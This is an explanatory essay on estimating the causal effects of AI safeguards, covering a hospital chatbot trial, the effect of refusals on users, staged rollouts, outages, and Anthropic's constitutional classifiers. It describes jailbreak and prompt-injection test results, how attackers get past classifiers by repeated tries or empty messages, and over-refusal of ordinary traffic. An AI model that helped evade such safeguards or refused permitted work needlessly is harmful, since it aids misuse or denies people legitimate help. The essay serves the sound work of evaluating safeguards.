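Sometimes a tool is offered to people at random, and they then decide whether to use it. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at a public hospital in China. When patients booked an appointment online with a participating doctor, the researchers randomly gave half of them a link to a medical chatbot. Patients used the chatbot before only 998 (17.1%) of the 5,828 visits for which they had access.

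The chatbot attached warnings to 70% of its mentions of general medication and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. Doctors' decisions shifted in the same directions. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Dividing these effects by the rate of use gives the effects among patients who used the chatbot because they had access, which are a 27-point drop in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests.

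The larger figures rely on the exclusion restriction, which may not hold here because the hospital also sent the same patients a separate message encouraging them to use the tool before their visit. A patient who ignored the link might still have thought harder about what to ask the doctor, or asked a different chatbot. If the message alone lowered prescriptions by one point among all the patients who received it, the effect of using the tool would be −21 points instead of −27.

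The estimate is large enough to be a reason to look for such effects. The researchers analysed 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits, so most patients asked the chatbot one question and got one answer. It would be surprising if that changed more than a quarter of prescribing decisions, although most users who answered a survey said they told their doctor about it.

Some evidence suggests that the offer didn't send many people to other AI tools. Doctors who saw some patients with access guessed that 25.2% of their patients had used AI beforehand, while doctors whose patients never had access guessed 16.2%. Half of the first group's patients had access and 17.1% of those used it, so the hospital's chatbot alone should produce a gap of about 8.5 points, close to the 9 points between the guesses. But guesses are weak data, and these don't show whether the message itself made patients better prepared.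 Sending comparison patients a message that encouraged them to prepare, with no link, would have controlled for that effect.

An offer can affect people in ways its designers didn't intend. In *The GPT Surprise* (2024), offering students GPT-4 in a large online coding class reduced engagement but raised exam performance among those who took it up. The exam estimate also assumes that the offer affected performance only through use of GPT-4 (the exclusion restriction), which fails if the offer discouraged some students who never used it.

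Chen and colleagues attribute the change in prescribing to *guardrails*, the cautious habits that developers train into their models partly to limit legal liability. The conversation logs make this plausible, but the trial compared a cautious chatbot with no chatbot, so its results don't separate the effect of the caution from the effect of everything else the chatbot said. When the researchers sent the same questions to six other models, the share of medication mentions with a clean recommendation ranged from 10% to 56%. Randomly assigning patients to a cautious or a less cautious model would come much closer to testing the guardrails.

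### Chance in the model's own replies

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request on one occasion and answer it on another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to estimate whether refusals make users give up on a conversation. In public logs of conversations with 15 models, he compared cases in which a model refused with cases in which it answered a similar prompt, and measured whether the user sent another message.

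Kireyev analysed each model separately on each set of conversations and got 13 estimates precise enough to interpret. In seven, a refusal significantly reduced the chance of another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points, with the largest reduction for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six were not distinguishable from zero. These models are old and their users were mostly enthusiasts on free research sites, so the method is now more interesting than the figures.

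Some of the gaps were far larger without adjustment. For the model Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who send risky prompts get most of the refusals, and they tend to leave early whatever the model replies.

This design has no instrument. The random draw inside the model would be an ideal one, but the logs contain only the prompt and the reply. The prompt sets the odds of a refusal, which may be 90% for one request and 5% for another, and the draw then determines whether the model refuses. If two users sent the same prompt under the same conditions, chance alone would decide which of them the model refused. In one model's log, a prompt for a story about characters from the film *Encanto* appeared ten times, and the model refused nine times and answered once.

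Most prompts have no such twin, so Kireyev had to measure how similar the prompts were. He used an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises a text's meaning, together with a score for how risky the prompt was. The estimate is right only if these capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. If the model reacts to a phrase from a known jailbreak and the embedding misses it, the comparison mixes determined attackers with ordinary users. This adjustment works like the one for plain and disguised requests in the invented test, but uses a far more detailed label.

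A developer that still runs the model could estimate the odds of refusal for each logged prompt by sending it to the model another 50 times with the same settings and counting the refusals. It could then compare refused and answered conversations with the same odds, without relying on the embedding to measure similarity.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) holds the input fixed by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, so differences between tasks or models can't explain why some runs fail. The comparison still can't show which part of a run caused the failure, because one early mistake may lead to both odd behaviour later and a bad result.

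### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Since nobody can prove that the embedding captured everything, Kireyev calculated how badly it would have to fail to overturn each result. The method, developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, uses pairs of similar conversations in which the model refused one user and answered the other. Only pairs in which exactly one user continued are informative. If refusals had no effect and the prompts were truly alike, the refused user would have stopped in about half of these pairs.

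Suppose a hidden feature multiplies the odds of a refusal by up to Γ (gamma) and also predicts almost perfectly who will stop. Even if refusals had no effect, the refused user could then be the one who stopped in as many as Γ/(1 + Γ) of the pairs, which is two-thirds if Γ is 2 and three-quarters if Γ is 3. Researchers report the value of Γ at which the result would no longer be statistically significant. If the refused user was the one who stopped in 80 out of 100 pairs, that value would be about 2.6.

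Kireyev treats a Γ of 3 or more as strong. Six of the 13 cases reach it with at least one way of forming pairs, including four of the seven with significant results. The other two, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, showed no clear effect in his main estimate. They reach 3 only when prompts are paired by risk score alone, which can match a request for code to "destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve. Their high Γ shows only that a poor comparison produced a large difference.

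The analysis covers hidden differences between prompts, but it counts users who abandon a refused conversation and paste the request into a new one as having stopped. In the three largest sets of conversations, about 80% of the closely matched pairs came from the same internet address, so often one person had sent nearly the same prompt twice. When Kireyev allowed only pairs from different addresses, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 went from −12 to −28 points. Those pairs were less alike, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large change makes the exact size of the effect hard to trust.

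A further message isn't always good for the developer, either. Across the 13 cases, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. In one GPT-3.5-turbo case, refusals appeared to increase continued use by 8 points, though not significantly. Many of those users sent empty messages to get another response, and the model often then produced what it had refused.

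### Staged rollouts

Developers often release a feature to one region or group of customers before the rest, so for a while the release date determines who has it. Suppose a filter reaches region A in March and region B in May. Between February and April, the share of harmful replies falls from 20% to 14% in A and from 18% to 16% in B, so the fall is 4 percentage points larger in A. If in April the filter acts on half of A's requests and none of B's, its estimated effect on those requests is −4 ÷ 0.5 = −8 percentage points.

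Economists call this a *fuzzy difference-in-differences*. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) applies it to an AI assistant for customer-service staff at Alibaba, using access to the assistant as the instrument for how much each person used it. Because the method compares changes, the regions or people can start at different levels. It works only if their outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the measure being tested, so A's rate would also have to have fallen by 2 points without the filter.

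An ordinary rollout may well not meet this condition. A company may start where it has the most abuse or where it expects the fewest complaints, and either choice can mean that the first group was already following a different trend. Data from several months before the launch can reveal a difference that already existed, but not one that began at the launch because of, for example, an election in region A or a new model released there along with the filter.

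Researchers may also struggle to find a usable rollout. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) studies what happens when programmers adopt Claude Code. The paper passes a test with false adoption dates and adjusts for programmers' earlier activity, but acknowledges that neither can settle whether adopters were already different. It lists regional rollouts, price changes and eligibility cut-offs as the variation that would be needed.

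Eligibility cut-offs would work well as instruments for some safeguards. For ChatGPT's teen version, an evaluator could compare users whose estimated ages fall just above and just below the cut-off, using the same method as for Facebook comments. Self-reported ages would be much less reliable for this, since a 17-year-old can claim to be 18.

### Outages

Users don't choose when an outage takes a tool away. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, used ChatGPT outages to study 113 students on two programming courses. They measured use by how closely a student's code resembled ChatGPT's own solutions, and their instrument was how long ChatGPT was down while the student worked on each question. Submitting code identical to ChatGPT's lowered grades on later questions by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the estimate without the instrument.

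The students didn't cause the outages, so using outages is better than comparing heavy and light users. But students who work slowly run into more outages. Lehmann and colleagues therefore held working time constant, which creates another problem because an outage can itself make a student take longer. Outages also stop students from asking for explanations, while the measure of use counts only copied code. If explanations help students learn, the analysis may understate the harm from copying.

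The instrument was also weak for the most important result. The usual measure of strength is the *F statistic*, which should be at least 10 by a common rule of thumb. It was 13.9 for copying on the current question but only 5.6 for copying on all earlier ones, so the figure of 0.06 is less certain than its significance test suggests.

Safeguards also have outages. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, describes a bug that for six months disrupted Facebook's system for moving harmful posts down the news feed. Smith (2022), in *'Massive ranking failure' meant Facebook showed users nudity, violence, and Russian misinformation*, reports that the visibility of such posts rose by up to 30% worldwide.

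The bug promoted some posts that the system should have demoted, so the 30% figure compares a working safeguard with one running in reverse. It doesn't measure how much the safeguard normally reduces their visibility. The failure was also global, so there were no unaffected users to show what would have happened otherwise. Russia invaded Ukraine during those six months, and that alone would have changed what people posted.

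A short, complete failure is easier to interpret. In May 2025, Community Notes disappeared from X for a few days, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual range. Little else is likely to have changed so abruptly, so the outage probably caused most of the fall. But it affected everyone, which left no unaffected group for comparison, and it was too short to show how volunteers would respond if their notes stayed invisible for months.

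An outage is most useful to an evaluator when it disables the safeguard on only some servers, users are spread across the servers at random, and logging continues. Such outages are rare, and a failure that also stops the logging, as happened with Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, leaves little to analyse. Rollouts are more promising because the developer controls them. If the developer randomizes the order in which regions or customers receive the safeguard and records from the first day where it is operating, the rollout becomes a randomized experiment, and everyone still gets the safeguard eventually.

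## When the people guarded against decide whether the safeguard applies

Patients in a drug trial may skip pills because they forget or have side effects, but rarely in order to cause harm. A safeguard against misuse is aimed at people who don't want it to apply. Someone who seriously wants help with a weapon has a reason to disguise the request, to try again after a refusal, and to go elsewhere if that fails. Senders therefore turn some requests into never-takers, and those senders may be the people the developer most needs to stop.

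### Weighting harm by severity

In the invented test, the classifier prevents 800 of the 2,250 harmful replies per 10,000 requests, or 36%. All 800 would have gone to requests that the classifier can recognise, so the complier effect mostly describes casual misuse. The test also counts every harmful reply equally. The next table shows what happens if a harmful reply to a never-taker does more damage, because people who disguise their requests well are more likely to act on the answer:

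| Weight of a harmful reply to a never-taker | Total harm, comparison | Total harm, assigned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,250 | 1,450 | 36% |
| 10 | 13,050 | 12,250 | 6% |
| 100 | 121,050 | 120,250 | 0.7% |

In every row, the unweighted effect of assignment is still −8 points and the complier effect −16 points. A developer whose case matched the last row could truthfully report 36% fewer harmful replies even though more than 99% of the harm remained.

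Weighted harm is closer to what the developer cares about but very hard to estimate. Suppose only 12 of the never-takers' 1,200 harmful replies reach people who could do serious damage, and each counts as much as 1,000 ordinary ones. By chance alone, the number of serious replies in the two conditions would typically differ by about 5, equivalent to 5,000 ordinary ones, which is six times the classifier's effect. Detecting that effect reliably would take about 3 million requests per condition. Reporting separate results for casual and skilled attackers is more practical.

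Getting past a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, studied attacks that had defeated an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32% under one kind of attack and 49% under another. An attacker who evades the classifier may therefore get a worse answer than an unguarded model would have given. Assignment then reduces harm even where the classifier never fires, which violates the exclusion restriction, and this time counting blocks understates the safeguard's benefit. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that degrade the answers less.

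### From requests to users

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a pair of classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. That is a rate per request, and a person who needs an answer can keep trying. If every try has the same chance of success, p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Applied to Anthropic's two rates, the formula gives:

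| Tries per user | Users who succeed, no classifiers | Users who succeed, with classifiers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 4.4% | −82 points |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 20% | −80 points |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 59% | −41 points |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 99% | −1 point |

On these assumptions, the classifiers stop 95% of the requests that would have succeeded, but hardly anyone who is willing to try 100 times.

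Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and warn that it may not hold if attackers adapt or if some requests are harder than others. Unequal difficulty makes the formula overestimate the share of users who succeed after repeated tries. In the extreme case, 4.4% of attackers have a method that always works and the rest never succeed, so the success rate is 4.4% per request and still 4.4% per user after 20 tries.

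Real results fall between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the tries had been independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attackers given 200 tries in one setting succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards therefore lowered the success rate at 200 tries by 21.5 percentage points, which nobody could have calculated from a single-try test.

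Attacks can have the same average success rate on one try but different success rates over many tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, repeatedly sent 100 harmful prompts to an older open model at settings that made its replies more or less random. The average success rate for one try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

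Assuming that attempts are independent can also make attackers look weaker than they are. People learn from refusals, so their tenth try may be better than their first. They also share what they find, so one success can lead to thousands more.

The assumption is most misleading when an attacker needs many answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's figures, models a scientific process with 50 steps that must all succeed. An attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step with full detail from the AI model, and a 50% chance with half the detail. The researchers assumed, based on their most successful tester, that an attacker facing the classifiers has a 60% chance of getting full detail at each step and a 40% chance of getting half. If the steps are independent, the classifiers reduce the chance of finishing by a median factor of about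 100,000.

Suppose instead that 60% of attackers find a method that gives full detail at every step, while the other 40% get half the detail throughout. The average amount of detail is unchanged, but the chance of finishing falls only from 7.7% to 4.6%. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and acknowledge that real steps aren't independent. They designed their tests with human attackers to find *universal jailbreaks*, which are methods that work on nearly every question in a field.

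Repeated tries also magnify grading errors. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a user who gets 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of being credited with at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues asked an older model 50 undisguised harmful questions, 100 times each. One grading method counted at least one success for all 50 questions, and another did so for only half.

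### Anthropic's classifiers in front of different people

The 2025 work tested classifiers on four populations, and the classifiers themselves were not always the same:

| Population | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 machine-written attacks | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| 5,000 live conversations | Refusals rose by 0.38 points, which was not statistically significant |
| 183 active paid testers over two months | Nobody found a universal jailbreak |
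| 339 participants in a public demo | Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

The paid testers tested a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The small rise in refusals comes from a later version, so the two results together don't show that a system with almost no extra refusals withstood those testers.

The choice of attacks also changed the measured effect. When Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the paid testers' prompts, 14% succeeded against the model without classifiers and 0.5% with them, a fall of 13.5 percentage points. The fall was 82 points for the machine-written attacks, which the researchers had kept only if they worked on a model with no safety training. Many testers had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer harmful. Neither set is a random sample of real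 attacks.

Participants in the demo sent more than 300,000 messages. Four of them, or 1.2%, passed all eight levels, which is about one success per 75,000 messages. The safeguard failed against the group as a whole, because somebody found a universal jailbreak and could have published it. All four successes came in the last two days, after five days without any. Participants may have learned as they went, but working through eight levels also takes time.

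Anthropic points out two ways in which the demo was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker might learn only by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged, but in a real deployment it could have responded to the attacks it saw.

The January 2026 system works in two stages. A *probe*, a classifier that uses the model's internal calculations and needs very little compute, screens all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether to refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing required.

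Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on live traffic in a *shadow deployment*, a form of silent logging. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. An evaluator could therefore report the application rate as 100%, 5.5% or 0.05%, depending on whether "applied" means screened, passed on or flagged for refusal. The second classifier, however good, cannot catch a dangerous exchange that the probe misses.

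Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts against the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testing of the older classifiers found 13 in 695,000 attempts. This is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because at the older rate testers would have expected to find about four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

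The results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme for an earlier two-stage version found one attack that got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### From blocked requests to harm in the world

An attack test shows how a safeguard handles the attacks the test's designers collected, but not how many people would send such attacks, how long they would keep trying, or whether the answers would help them hurt anyone.

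Refusal rates on live traffic mainly measure how often harmless users are refused. Suppose dangerous requests are as rare as the election violations Anthropic reported, one in 50,000. A system that refuses one request in 2,000 and catches every dangerous one would refuse 24 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If it missed all the dangerous requests, its refusal rate would fall only from 0.05% to 0.048%, a change too small for anyone watching that rate to notice.

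*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges this gap. Testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to connect the two. They estimate yearly harm by multiplying three quantities:

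- the number of attempts each year
- the damage from a successful attempt
- the average chance of success, given how much time attackers will spend

Testers measure how much time the safeguard adds. If an attacker needs ten weeks with an unguarded assistant and would spend another six getting past the safeguard, then in the model, their chance of success after 16 weeks is the same as it would have been after ten weeks without the safeguard.

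Here is an invented case with 100 attackers a year. Ninety are casual and give up after four weeks, while ten are determined and will work for a year. The safeguard adds ten weeks:

| Situation | Success, casual | Success, determined | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Assistant without safeguard | 2% | 20% | 3.8 |
| Assistant with safeguard | 0% | 18% | 1.8 |

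The safeguard prevents 2.0 successes a year, 1.8 of them by casual attackers. Among determined attackers, the unguarded assistant adds 1.5 successes a year and the safeguard removes only 0.2 of those. With the safeguard, the assistant still adds 1.3 successes a year compared with not releasing it.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of them from expert judgement. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it leaves out skilled groups that might get past a safeguard faster. Its advantage is that developers must state the missing quantities to use it, whereas they can ignore them if they report only a success rate of 4.4%.

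### Attackers who go elsewhere

A blocked user may turn to another model, and the company that blocked them would record that as harm prevented. If half of each group in the table switched to an equally capable model with no safeguard, there would be 2.8 successes a year instead of 1.8. The safeguard would then prevent 1.0 successes a year instead of 2.0, although the company's records of those attackers would look just as good.

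*Displacement* can also happen within one company's products. According to *Behold Mythos!*, developers can set Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 either to refuse a flagged request or to pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. When the request is passed on, the safeguard's effect is the difference between the two models' replies, which may be much smaller than the difference between a reply and a refusal.

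Other companies' models also affect the comparison with "no assistant". If a rival already offers the same help without a safeguard, a new assistant adds almost no risk, with or without a safeguard. Every developer could make this argument about the others, and if they all acted on it, nobody would have safeguards. The effect of one company's safeguard is therefore a different estimand from the effect of safeguards across the industry, and a trial at one company can't estimate the industry-wide effect.

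Researchers can measure some displacement in a human uplift study. They could randomly assign each participant a guarded or an unguarded model, let everyone use any other tools, and grade the finished task instead of the model's replies. The task would have to be a harmless stand-in, and volunteers may not search for alternatives as hard as real attackers would.

### Attackers who adapt

Even a well-run randomized test measures a safeguard's effect on people who have had limited time to adapt to it. Suppose that after the invented classifier launches, the senders of 1,000 of the 5,000 complier requests learn to disguise them as well as the never-takers do. The harm rate for these requests would be 4% if the classifier still caught them and 20% if it had never existed, but it is now 30% because the disguise also makes the model less likely to refuse. The effect of assignment shrinks from −8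 to −5.4 points. Dividing by the new difference in application rates gives −13.5, which understates the −16-point effect on the remaining compliers because the classifier has changed the other senders' behaviour without firing on their requests.

Old attacks are a poor test for the same reason. The attacks that lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy so much came from testing after the 2025 paper, so a developer who only reran the original 10,000 attacks would have missed them.

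Developers adapt as well. Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because attackers still need time to complete their projects. A developer who can fix the problem or restrict access within a month would therefore act in time. They note that this would not work for harms that take only a few days to carry out.

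### Worst case or average?

Some evaluators judge a safeguard by the worst that a capable attacker can do to it. Attackers choose which requests to send, so good performance on requests that no dangerous person sends is little reassurance. A single method of attack can spread quickly, and a single success with a weapon could do more harm than everything else the safeguard prevents. Evaluators can also search for failures without estimating how common attacks are. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that such testing can serve as an "existence proof", since one example is enough to show that a flaw exists. Google DeepMind gives its testers extra advantages because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers do.

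Skilled people eventually get past most safeguards, so this standard can't distinguish between very different safeguards if it records only whether someone broke them. Finding no failure is also inconclusive, as the experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme showed. And a worst-case test gives a developer no reason to avoid refusing 44% of ordinary traffic.

Others prefer to estimate the average effect on real users. Much harm involves people who don't try to get past a safeguard, such as someone in distress who asks about self-harm. A filter that an expert can defeat in an afternoon may still protect most of these people. A randomized trial on live traffic can estimate the average effect, which can then be weighed against the drawbacks of needless refusals. But months of traffic may contain no attempt to cause a catastrophe, and a safeguard that catches only easy cases can still score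 well. An average over a prepared set of attacks depends on who chose the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify the attackers' goals, their resources and what counts as success before comparing rates.

The average is the right guide for harms that add up over many users, provided the evaluator counts users as well as requests. Worst-case testing should carry more weight for harms that a few people could cause, because the average can be badly misleading there.

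Even then, the time and skill needed to defeat a safeguard are more informative than whether anyone managed it. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, four attacks on the older classifiers got the model to answer every target question in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. These attacks took an average of 27 hours. Only one attack did so against an improved version, and it took 100 hours. Five attacks are too few for a firm comparison, and the testers reported their own hours. But evaluators can use such measurements to rank two safeguards that both eventually fail, and Clymer and colleagues need the added time to estimate harm.
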